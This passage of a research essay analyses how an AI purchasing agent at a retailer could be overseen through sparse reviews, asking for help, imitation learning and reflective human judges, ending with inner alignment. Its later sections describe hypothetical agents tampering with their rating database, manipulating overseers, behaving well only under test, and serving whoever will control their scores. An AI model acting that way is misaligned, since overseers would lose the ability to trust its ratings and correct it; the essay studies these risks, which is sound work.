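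These results are encouraging for the average loss, but the guarantee is too loose to rule out the harmful purchases. Those purchases add at most 0.000001 to the average loss, and with 100 reviews a day the guarantee allows 19,000 times that amount. Even if the buyers rated every purchase for a year, it would allow about 60 times that amount. Changing the scale so that a forced-labor purchase counts as 1 and an ordinary mistake as 0.001 doesn't help, because the table's losses would then be in units of forced-labor purchases.

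In general, no other method can guarantee a much better result. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for any method with at most $m$ answers, regret can be at least $0.14\,n/\sqrt{m}$, even with only two options. The agent can learn faster if one of its strategies never makes a mistake, because the loss per purchase is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. But the retailer would have to know that one of the thousand strategies was perfect.

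Consulting before acting also helps less than one might hope when consultations are very rare. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies an agent that can ask for the best action $k$ times in $T$ decisions. If it gets feedback only when it asks, its regret is at most twice the smaller of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{T^2 \ln N}{k^2}$$

The right-hand expression falls much faster as $k$ grows, but at the retailer it is the smaller one only above about 10,000 questions a day.

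### Making an expensive judge affordable

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is Christiano's proposal for training an agent when it is impractical for a judge to rate every attempt at a task. The agent receives ratings for a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. It can still learn from the unrated attempts, for instance by training a model to predict the missing ratings or by learning what usually happens after each action.

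The number of ratings a developer can afford depends on how much the judge costs compared with the agent. If a rating costs ten times as much as an attempt, rating one attempt in ten doubles the total cost. At the retailer, a \$400 review might cost 40,000 times as much as the computing power for one purchase decision. Reviewing one purchase in 100,000 would then add 40 percent to the cost of running the agent, which is a lot but may well be worth it.

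The success of Christiano and colleagues with sparse human feedback in 2017 is encouraging, but their agents repeatedly met similar situations, so each rating was useful in many of them. It is less clear that the method can match ordinary reinforcement learning on work as varied as a retailer's, where the overseer rates only one purchase in 100,000.

Christiano also points out that needing less feedback is very different from needing none. From millions of unrated files, the agent might learn that some directors have run several companies and that some of those companies were involved in scandals, but it can't learn from those files alone whether the buyer cares about either fact.

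Choosing which cases to rate can also make each rating more useful. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* suggests rating the cases most likely to be informative instead of a random subset. For yes-or-no predictions, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, had the learner request labels more often when its advisers disagreed. This needed far fewer labels than standard methods while keeping the best possible worst-case guarantee.

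Christiano gives an example of an error that random checks rarely catch. An AI has to determine whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer asks the same question about each half of the range, checks that the answers are consistent, picks one half at random and repeats until a single number is left, which a person can check. If the AI's only false belief is that 1 is prime, its answers are all consistent, but its answer to the original question is wrong. The random path reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the AI will give about 8,000 wrong answers before it is corrected. According to Arbital, the overseer needs some way to direct attention to the surprising cases.

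### Agents that ask before they act

An agent that can recognize an unfamiliar case can ask about it before acting, which might prevent a disaster. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that asking first can work even if some errors are permanent.

Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, even a clever agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error.

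In their model, the agent can ask a mentor at any step. The mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does it. Nobody resets the agent after a mistake. The aim is for the agent to earn almost as much reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point, while asking less and less often.

Their proof builds on an earlier algorithm that Plaut and two colleagues designed to avoid catastrophe. With that algorithm, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks toward zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. An agent that makes nearly the same choices as its mentor will also end up in nearly the same situations. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent's regret is at most $T+1$ times the limit on its extra risk. For an agent with two possible actions, the results are

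$$\text{questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\Big)\right) \qquad \text{regret} = O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{\frac{2n}{2n+1}}\log T\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation, $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets, and $d$ measures how complicated the mentor's policy might be. $L$ limits how much can go wrong when the agent applies what it learned in one situation to a nearby one. Both totals grow more slowly than $T$, so the agent eventually becomes almost self-sufficient.

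"Eventually" may be a long time. If we ignore the constants and logarithms, an agent buying for a retailer whose purchases differ in only one measurement would need to ask about 255,000 questions a day in the first year, or 2.5 percent of purchases. With ten measurements, the share would rise to about 59 percent. A real supplier file contains far more than ten. These figures are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

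The result also depends on an assumption about $\sigma$ that prevents the environment from concentrating on particular situations. Plaut and colleagues explain that this stops rare pathological cases from dominating the analysis. The retailer is worried about those cases, particularly if a crooked supplier is looking for them. A stricter limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy can replace this assumption. The earlier work proved that without either condition, no algorithm can both avoid catastrophe and ask the mentor less and less often, even in a simple environment.

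### An imitator with several theories

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes another agent that asks when it is unsure. It tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and considers many models of that person. At each step it gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the most credible models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder as its chance of asking.

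Suppose the retailer's agent has two credible models of the buyer. One ignores directors and gives a 95 percent chance that the buyer would take the heaters. The other includes directors and gives 5 percent. The agent takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it buys 5 percent of the time, refuses 5 percent of the time, and asks the other 90 percent. If both models gave 95 percent, it would buy the heaters 95 percent of the time, refuse 5 percent of the time, and never ask.

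If the true model of the demonstrator is always among the credible ones, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the credible group with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Here $w$ is the weight the agent gave that model at the start, and $\alpha$ sets how unlikely a model must become before the agent drops it. The chance of asking at step $t$, written $\theta_t$, satisfies

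$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. Since this sum is finite, the agent's questions must become rarer. They also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator. Unlike most earlier work, this result doesn't assume any limit on how bad the event could be.

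Greater caution sharply raises the limit in this formula. With two actions, $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1/100{,}000$, the true model survives with a probability of at least 99 percent, but the limit on the sum is about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$. The retailer's agent could ask about every purchase for 13 billion years without exceeding that limit.

In practice the agent can do much better. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and an imitator that considered about half a million possible models of her choices. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. It asked about 4 percent of the recommendations, since most steps didn't involve one. The test was favorable because the true model was always among those the imitator considered.

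### When the agent is sure and wrong

That condition is unlikely to hold for a real person, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. If every model the agent considers leaves out directors, the models will all agree about the heaters and the agent won't ask, even if it is set to ask more often when models disagree.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has a similar difficulty, because it needs to measure exactly how far a new situation is from familiar ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call "a very unsolved problem". For example, the heater supplier may look much like a thousand honest suppliers in every measurement except the director's name.

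Mistakes that never reach an overseer may be common. The figures from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in the 280 low-confidence answers that went to people. The other 125 or so were in answers that the system would not have sent to anyone.

Random checks don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they give confident mistakes the same tiny chance of review as any others. The retailer therefore needs some random reviews even if its agent is good at asking. If it gave half of its 100 reviews to the agent's questions, the margin of error on a day's approval rate would grow from about 6 percentage points to 8. The average wait before a random review picked out a confident, harmful purchase would grow from 27 years to 55. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the agent's questions prevent some of the other mistakes.

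### Looking where the damage would be

The retailer can also review purchases more often when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a quick screen flags 10,000 purchases a day as risky, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If the buyers review 50 of the flagged purchases a day, each has a 0.5 percent chance of review, and the buyers will see a harmful one about every 25 days instead of every 10,000 days.

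This is a large improvement, but the agent will still make about 250 harmful purchases before the buyers see the first. The improvement also depends on the screen very rarely raising false alarms. If the screen flagged 100,000 purchases to find the same eight harmful ones, the wait would rise to 250 days. For the two harmful purchases it misses, the wait doubles from 50,000 days to 100,000, because only half of the reviews now cover unflagged purchases. An order for 4,000 space heaters could easily be one of the missed purchases, since neither its price nor its product suggests forced labor.

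Another remedy is to create the rare cases deliberately. In *Learning with Catastrophes*, Christiano suggests that before an agent acts in the real world, we search for situations in which it would do something catastrophic and train it not to. The retailer could write 1,000 fake supplier files with disreputable directors hidden in them. Its buyers would see more of these dangerous cases in a week than random review would show them in thousands of years.

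This process eventually produces an agent that avoids every catastrophe if the search is unlimited, the judge recognizes every catastrophe, the agent can learn, and a safe policy exists. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can search them all. Christiano proposes training a second AI to find the agent's failures, though he doesn't think this would be enough alone. The judge may also need AI help to recognize a catastrophic action that looks harmless.

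Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that users may stumble on dangerous inputs the testers never tried, or may search for them with greater resources. An AI could also behave well on purpose when it suspects a test. As failures become rarer, finding the next one can take a prohibitive amount of computing power. *Online Learning 2* adds a more basic requirement that someone have at least a roughly correct idea of where the catastrophes are. For example, a retailer that had never heard of forced labor wouldn't include it in its test files.

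The strongest protection against irreversible catastrophes is to require a person's approval before certain actions, however confident the agent is. Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* suggests that the overseer first check whether a plan is safe, with help from another AI, and can then wait a long time to see whether it was effective. The retailer could check suppliers for forced labor before paying them and leave questions about profit to the random reviews.

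There are again too many cases to review carefully. Four-hour reviews of each day's 10,000 flagged purchases would take 5,000 people. Ten-minute reviews would take about 210 people, but the student programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues also had ten minutes per program, and they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for controls on AI agents in 63 public papers and documents. Monitoring records, which can help reconstruct what went wrong, were clearly visible in 37 of these, but only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only two described how to recover from a bad action. Companies may have controls that they don't publish.

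### Would the buyer notice?

The calculations so far apply to buyers who recognize every harmful file they open. If buyers recognize only a fifth of those files, the average wait under random review grows from 27 years to 137.

A fifth is not especially pessimistic. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, groups with AI assistance did about that well on the items the AI got wrong, even though the AI was wrong about a third of the time and they had plenty of reason to be suspicious. A buyer who reviews two random files a day would see a one-in-a-million purchase about once in 1,400 years.

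People find it hard to stay alert for errors that almost never happen. Shi and DiFranzo also warn of approval fatigue, but they don't measure how many faults people miss because of it. Existing studies of people checking AI work mostly involve mistakes that are common enough to count, so they probably overstate how well a bored expert would catch very rare ones.

The retailer could measure this by adding two fake files with known problems to each day's reviews. If the buyers caught 45 of the 60 planted in a month, their detection rate would be 75 percent, give or take 11 points. The regular practice might also help keep them alert. But the test would only measure how well they spot the kinds of problems someone at the retailer thought to plant.

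## Does longer reflection give better judgments or only different ones?

The retailer can grade its buyers on the planted files because it knows what it hid in them. Many of the questions it might put to a reflective overseer have no known answer to check against. Suppose a buyer refuses the heaters after four hours because of the director's history, but approves them after four weeks of reading and discussion, having concluded that shunning everyone connected with the old firm does its workers no good. An agent that tracks approval after long reflection will buy the heaters. This is an improvement only if the four weeks made the buyer's judgment better, not just different.

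The retailer could check part of the new verdict. Company records may show whether the director ran the factory, and economists could study whether such boycotts help workers, though that might take years. But records can't settle how much those workers matter compared with customers who need cheap heaters, because that is a question of value. More time can clearly help the buyer check the records. Whether it also helps with the question of value depends on what makes a value judgment good, and philosophers disagree about that.

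### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

On one view, an ideal judge can't be mistaken about right and wrong, because an action is right if that judge would favor it. Roderick Firth gave a well-known version in 1952. A summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists the traits of Firth's ideal observer, who knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake and no strong passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The facts have to be nonmoral, or the theory would be circular, defining right actions as those favored by someone who already knows which actions are right. Jason Kawall explains that this observer's attitude makes an action right, rather than just reliably indicating that it is.

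This standard is hard for a buyer to meet. Someone who earns a bonus for finding cheap stock has a personal stake, and four more weeks of thought won't remove it.

Peter Railton's theory starts from a particular person, which brings it closer to the reflective overseer. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines a person, A, who becomes A+ by gaining complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want themselves to want it if they were back in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

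It matters that A+ gives advice. Overton (1996), reviewing work by the philosopher Michael Smith, distinguishes asking your fully rational self for advice from copying what that self does. In an article on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. This person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and has no wish to look. Similarly, a buyer who knew everything about the heater supplier wouldn't need a factory inspection, but might well advise the real buyer to order one. A designer who asks what the ideal buyer would *do* can therefore end up with an agent that skips the inspection.

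Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only recognizes this. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a fully informed person who estimates a one-in-five chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. The real chance explains the estimate. On this account, reflection can give better judgments because it can bring a person's view closer to facts that were already there. But Railton warns that giving someone that much knowledge might change their psychology, and with it the wants that the process is supposed to measure.

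He is also defining what is good for a person, which may not be what is morally right. He discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who can agree that his attitude is unjust and still ask why that should matter to him. A fully informed buyer could likewise be indifferent to forced labor.

Smith tried to close this gap in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) recounts that the book's standard was whether desires would survive reasoned criticism. To meet it, a person must be free of ignorance and error, vividly imagine the alternatives, and have general desires that fit together. Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things, so Smith added that everyone who met them would have to converge on the same desires. Without that convergence, nothing would be desirable in the objective sense he was after.

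Thirty years later, Smith no longer thinks this approach can succeed. He still believes that reason supports morality, but now looks for the argument in what it takes to be an agent at all. His change of mind doesn't refute the ideal-adviser view, but anyone who assumes that careful thinkers will end up agreeing can no longer cite Smith's book as his current position.

### Can one judge compare very different lives?

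An ideal adviser has to compare the lives a person might lead, but the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible to do properly. As crazy88 and their co-author explain his argument, a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, but living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A retired general, for example, can't find out what life is like for someone who has never seen a war. Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

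Sobel doesn't think this works. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser insane. He also objects that ideal versions of the same person at 30 and at 60 may give conflicting advice. And an adviser who has known a perfect existence might see an ordinary life much as we would see our own after severe mental damage, and conclude that the person living it would be better off dead.

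Connie Rosati published related objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first starts from the idea that what is good for people has to connect with what they care about. Don Loeb describes the appeal of this idea in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). It is hard to see why you would take an interest in your own good if it had nothing to do with what moves you. But an ideal adviser may care about different things than the person being advised. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how it feels to have a friend who freely points out your faults, and a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by anything this adviser recommends.

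Rosati's second objection is that the idea of such an adviser may not be coherent. A person can compare ice cream flavors without changing their tastes, but to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, they would have to become a different kind of person for each. An adviser who could do that would be so changeable that they'd have no personality left with which to prefer either life.

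A buyer has a much smaller task than choosing a life, but it may still raise Rosati's problem. If a judge could fully appreciate what both forced labor and a winter in an unheated apartment are like, each experience might change how much the other seemed to matter.

Defenders can reply that an adviser doesn't have to be perfect, since people make rough comparisons between lives all the time and often get the easy cases right. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what moves them. On that view, someone who lacks empathy but would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

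Norlin's reply is probably the most useful here. He argues that Rosati shows an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. Rosati also describes more ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. A buyer with four quiet hours and a full file reasonably fits that description, so the objections are much stronger against a century of reflection than against an afternoon of it.

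### Reflection that ends in different places

The philosopher David Enoch asks why ideal conditions should matter. We replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, rest and information improve a buyer's judgment about who ran the factory because the answer doesn't depend on the buyer. But if reflection creates the answer to how much the workers matter, it is unclear why a rested, informed buyer should have more authority than a tired one.

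The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no neutral way to choose among methods of reflection. Full information doesn't settle the choice, because knowing every fact doesn't tell you how to weigh one value against another. You could rely on the standards of reasoning you accept now, but these may conflict with each other or be mistaken. You could instead use the standards you would accept after reflecting, but you would first have to choose a kind of reflection. Approving of a method after going through it isn't enough to justify it, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing.

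Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may consider it brainwashing but would call it an insight after reading it. If the buyer's four weeks of reflection include a reading list, somebody has to decide whether such a book belongs on it.

The order of the reading could matter too. A simple model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how reflection can lead to a stable view that could have been different. Suppose the buyer starts with one argument for giving the director a second chance and one against. Each new argument that convinces the buyer falls on one side with a probability equal to that side's current share, perhaps because people look harder for arguments they already agree with. The shares move less and less as arguments accumulate, so the buyer's view settles.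 But the final share in favor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two copies of the same buyer who reflect separately will end up on opposite sides half the time. The side that gets the first new argument ends up with the larger share three times out of four.

If 60 percent of the convincing arguments favor a second chance regardless of what the buyer already thinks, every copy ends up at 60 percent. A single buyer can't tell these two situations apart by noticing that their own view has become stable. The retailer would have to compare several buyers who had reflected separately.

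Carlsmith accepts that a person's possible ideal selves may disagree a good deal. They can still agree that some choices are mistakes, since hardly any of them would want to spend their resources eating bricks. He suggests treating these selves as advisers whom the person may choose to trust or not. At the retailer, if nine out of ten buyers refused a purchase after separate reflection, that would be a strong reason to refuse it, but if they split evenly, somebody would still have to decide what the company cares about.

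The best-known AI proposal that relies on convergence is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described in 2004. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An AI would work this out once and use the result to decide what kind of superintelligence to create. A comment below the article by crazy88 and their co-author describes the basic step, in which the AI models how a person makes decisions, replaces the person's beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. Someone about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, would get water. The comment concedes that an accurate model of a real person would be very messy and hard to extract consistent advice from.

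The article defends the proposal against Sobel by distinguishing it from ideal-adviser theories. Those theories define what is good for a person, so they must give a plausible answer in every case, while the AI only needs a reasonably accurate estimate. It could simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, then let them vote and trade with each other. This offers a way to settle conflicting advice without amnesia. But no version would have lived all the lives it was voting on, and the versions might still look down on the original person. Choosing them at random could also lead to "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive the person mad.

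This defense works well if there is a right answer for the AI to estimate. If the versions disagree about second chances because there isn't one, a vote gives the AI a decision but doesn't make that decision more accurate. Agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, since every version might fall for the same bad argument.

### A judge who has thought for too long

Christiano also worries that long reflection might change the judge's motives. In the original essay on Arbital, he says that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. The thought experiment itself could have this effect, because an imagined buyer who had spent 100 years at the same desk without aging would have strong reason to suspect that their surroundings weren't real. If the buyer decided that the factory workers weren't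 real either, their rating of the heaters would be useless to the retailer, even if they had reasoned flawlessly from the evidence they had.

This is one reason Christiano prefers a few hours of thought, which stay close to ordinary life and leave less time to explore ideas that nobody anticipated. Limiting the judge to four hours makes the judge's mistakes more likely to be ones that the retailer already knows how to recognize, though four hours may not be enough to think about forced labor.

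Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano is more confident about changing the overseer. He says that approval-directed agents want their overseers to become wiser, so the overseer changes while the overseer's values stay the same. This fails if the overseer's motives change. Christiano would strengthen the overseer in small steps, but small changes can add up. Suppose each new overseer disagrees with the previous one on 1 percent of purchases. After 50 steps, the latest overseer could disagree with the first on up to half of all purchases. The retailer would therefore have to keep comparing each new overseer's verdicts with an ordinary buyer's, not just with the previous overseer's.

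Christiano also points out that an approval-directed agent locks in very little, because nobody has to decide what to do about a situation until it arises. This is a good reason to start with short reflection. A retailer that begins with four hours can extend the time later, once it has seen how an extra day changes its buyers' verdicts. If it begins with a century and the imagined judge has lost interest in the world, the agent will consult that same judge about whether to help correct the mistake.

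### Which influences should count as reasoning

How long someone thinks may matter less than what influences them while they think. The buyer might change their mind about the heaters after visiting the factory, after a year of reassuring notes from the agent, or at two in the morning after 12 hours of reading. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski proposes judging a conclusion by whether legitimate reasoning produced it.

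He starts with endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a statement $X$ if, on learning Bob's probability for it, she would expect to adopt the same one:

$$P_{\text{Alice}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(X) = p\big) = p$$

One well-known principle of rationality requires people to endorse all their own future opinions in this way. Demski thinks this is unrealistic for humans. Your future self usually knows more, but you wouldn't trust yourself to remember a year from now what you ate for lunch yesterday. You also wouldn't defer to opinions you'd form while drunk, dreaming or exhausted, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk.

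An AI that fully endorsed its future opinions would shut down on Tuesday if people would predictably conclude on Wednesday that it should have. That would be useful, but if the AI could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it might treat their future approval as a good reason to go ahead. Demski proposes that the AI trust future opinions according to how legitimately people will have arrived at them. Approval that the AI gets through manipulation or by seizing control of the feedback shouldn't count.

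At the retailer, this would mean accepting a change of mind that followed a factory visit and discounting one that followed the agent's notes. The length of reflection would no longer matter most. Four hours of reflection alone might deserve more trust than four weeks with a persuasive AI, but less than four weeks with honest colleagues.

It is hard to say what makes reasoning legitimate. Demski lists dozens of possible signs, such as valid logic, fair consideration of several hypotheses, conclusions that survive attempts to disprove them, and separate arguments that reach the same conclusion. He suspects that legitimacy is about as complicated as human values, so AI systems would have to keep learning about it together with people. He also warns that ruling out many forms of manipulation but missing some could easily be catastrophic. The approach works only if a system that starts with a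 roughly correct idea of legitimacy gets better at recognizing it over time, and Demski hasn't shown that it would.

A commenter on the post objects that people also disagree about what counts as legitimate, and that slightly different notions of legitimacy could lead to very different conclusions. The objection is fair because it brings back Carlsmith's problem of choosing a method. Demski's proposal is still of practical use to the retailer. Buyers who disagree about second chances can probably agree that a bribed, exhausted or misled colleague shouldn't decide. They can also set such rules before they know which verdict the rules will favor.

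### What time and information do for real judges

The experiments relevant to the modest version of reflection mostly use questions with known answers. In the study by Evans and colleagues, extra time alone helped volunteers less than the researchers had expected. New information can make a much bigger difference. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, ratings of one chatbot fell sharply once buyers learned whether their purchases met their requirements. Much like Lonnie, these shoppers still wanted the same thing but found out that they hadn't got it.

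Evidence also helped the people who checked facts for Jain and colleagues. The whole system's accuracy rose by only two percentage points, but people checked only about one sentence in seven. To produce that gain, they had to get about 38 more of their 280 sentences right, an improvement of nearly 14 percentage points in their own accuracy.

Discussion seems to help when it exposes a judge to an opposing case. In Carro and colleagues' study, people benefited from a debate but not from a single AI's argument, and debate didn't reliably help AI judges. A month of discussion could therefore improve or worsen an overseer's judgment, depending on who takes part and whether anyone argues the other side.

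For an AI judge, more computation can mean a longer chain of reasoning or many separate verdicts and a majority vote. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but doesn't necessarily make it agree more often with experts. Suppose an AI gives the experts' verdict 80 percent of the time on most purchases. On the other 30 percent of purchases, a bias toward long, polished files means that it gives the experts' verdict only 40 percent of the time. If its errors are otherwise independent, voting has the following effect:

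| Verdicts in each vote | Agreement with the experts | Agreement between two separate votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 63% |
| 25 | 75% | 92% |
| 101 | 71% | 99% |

The first 25 verdicts cancel out many random mistakes. With more votes, the majority settles firmly on the biased answer for the polished files, and agreement with the experts falls back toward 70 percent. A developer who looked only at consistency would choose the largest number of votes and make the judge worse. A longer chain of reasoning might help the AI notice the bias, or it might help it justify the same verdict more persuasively. The developer has to compare the results with expert verdicts to find out which.

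That comparison is easy to interpret if the experts know who ran the factory, but much harder if they are deciding how much a forced laborer's suffering should count against a cheap heater. An AI that agrees with ethicists more often after ten minutes than after ten seconds has become better at predicting ethicists. Railton, Carlsmith and the others disagree about whether this makes its value judgments better.

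The retailer can still test whether longer reflection brings its own buyers closer to agreement. It could choose 40 purchases that raise questions of value and assign two buyers to each. Both would record a verdict after four hours, then spend four weeks on the purchase and record another. One buyer would begin with the workers' accounts and the other with the supplier's record since the scandal. If the two buyers in each pair agreed much more often after four weeks than after four hours, their judgments would be converging despite the different starting points. If they became more certain but agreed no more often, the extra time would mostly be giving them reasons to believe whatever they read first.

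At \$100 an hour, the 12,800 hours of work would cost \$1.28 million, about as much as 32 days of ordinary reviews. Forty pairs would reveal a large change in agreement but not a small one. The buyers should also explain each change of mind to colleagues who saw only the four-hour file, because those colleagues can say whether the reasons would have persuaded them.

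## Will a trained agent track the overseer its designers specified?

Suppose the retailer chooses as its overseer a buyer who has four hours and the full file, and trains its agent on that buyer's ratings. After a year, the agent earns high ratings in almost every review. The retailer still doesn't know what the agent is aiming at, because several different aims would have earned those ratings.

| What the agent aims at | Ordinary purchases | The agent gets write access to the ratings database | A gang will control the database before the ratings go in |
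|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the careful buyer would endorse | Follows the buyer's judgment | Leaves the ratings alone | Follows the buyer's judgment |
| Producing a high recorded score | Follows the buyer's judgment | Raises its own ratings | Pleases the gang |
| Predicting whoever will control the scores | Follows the buyer's judgment | Leaves the ratings alone | Pleases the gang |

Ratings can favor one of these aims over another only if training includes cases like those in the last two columns. A retailer is unlikely to hand its database to a gang to train an agent, and if it simulates such a case, the agent may notice that the case isn't real.

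Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was scored on. Choosing a better overseer only changes that objective, so even a perfect choice doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue it.

### The 2019 exchange

Wei Dai lists inner alignment among the unsolved problems in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and much of the discussion below the post is about it. Alex Turner objected that a capable oracle might affect its own labels. Dai asked whether simple precautions wouldn't at least make that much less likely, while Christiano answered that gradient descent won't optimize for tampering.

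Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It nudges the network's parameters $\theta$ in whatever direction would have reduced the error on the latest case. If $o$ is the oracle's answer, $y$ is the label and the error is $(o-y)^2$, training uses the slope

$$2(o-y)\,\nabla_\theta\, o$$

This treats the label as a fixed number. If the oracle can influence the label, the true gradient has a second term, $-2(o-y)\,\nabla_\theta\, y$, and following it would train the oracle to move the label toward its answer. Ordinary training omits that term, so it never pushes the oracle toward changing labels.

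Training doesn't reliably push against tampering, either. An oracle that reduces its error to zero by tampering also has a slope of zero, so training stops correcting it. Christiano accepted this, but pointed out that the same is true of any system that interferes with its own training or copies itself to another machine. He therefore thought the problem belonged with inner alignment, and found it hard to see how anyone could usefully study the two separately.

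Dai then explained that one oracle might try to minimize the real distance between its answer and the label, while another might try to minimize the number that the scoring program prints. The two behave identically in every training case without tampering, so telling them apart would require looking inside them. Dai soon noticed that even the first oracle, the better of the two, might try to change the label, and so came to want an oracle that acts as if it had no influence.

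The other worry was that an oracle might sacrifice accuracy now to get easier questions later. A commenter, Ofer, described a learning method that would produce this behavior. The method scrambles all the model's parameters whenever the model fails and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long enough run, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, possibly by arranging its own future successes.

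Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't do this, because it moves away from parameters that make the current answer worse. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to methods that imitate evolution. Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on doing well within each episode.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, distinguished two ways an agent could come to care about later episodes. The designers may mistakenly set an objective that rewards it for doing so, for example by keeping whichever models do best over many episodes. Ordinary training might also produce such an agent, because agents of this kind are easier for training to find. Dai doubted this, since training could keep turning down any parameter that controls how far ahead the agent looks. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning agents do look ahead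 within an episode, and that if the boundary between episodes is messy, as it is in the real world, the natural way to generalize is to keep looking ahead past it.

Neither Dai nor Hubinger proved their case. Dai's point seems stronger for an oracle that gives a single answer, and Hubinger's for the retailer's agent, which negotiates for days with suppliers it will meet again. Dai came to think that inner alignment can fail in so many ways that researchers should try to solve it in general instead of ruling out failures one at a time.

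### When someone else will control the ratings

The gang in the table stands in for the hostile government or AI that Dai's oracle might predict will take over its training data. An oracle could start serving this future owner even if it predicts labels perfectly, because it may be right that the owner will write them.

The takeover doesn't have to be likely. Suppose the buyer would rate heaters from supplier A at 0.80 and heaters from supplier B at 0.78. A gang that owns supplier B would enter 0 for A and 1 for B. If the agent thinks the gang has a probability $q$ of controlling the database by the time the rating goes in, it expects

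$$\mathbb{E}[A] = 0.80\,(1-q) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[B] = 0.78\,(1-q) + q$$

and it picks B as soon as $q$ exceeds about 2 percent. A purchase the buyer feels strongly about would take a much higher probability. But the gang could collect a great many close decisions without ever touching the database, provided that the agent takes the threat seriously.

Dai also describes a stranger version, in which the oracle might conclude, "perhaps correctly in some sense", that it probably lives in a simulation whose operators will at some point step in and change the labels. An oracle in the real world would reason the same way as its simulated copies, so it would also give the answer the operators want. This behavior is hard to train away because every label is honest until the expected intervention, and an oracle waiting for that intervention predicts the honest labels as well as any other oracle.

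The retailer can reduce the more ordinary risk by entering ratings quickly and keeping copies that no single party can alter. Slow reflection increases this risk, because a rating that arrives in four weeks leaves more time for someone to take over than one that arrives the same afternoon.

### Approving the agent's thoughts

In the original 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano admits a version of this problem, which is that Arthur might be approval-directed only on the surface. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide what to calculate, and he may choose calculations because they help him predict well. He would then have an internal goal of predicting well.

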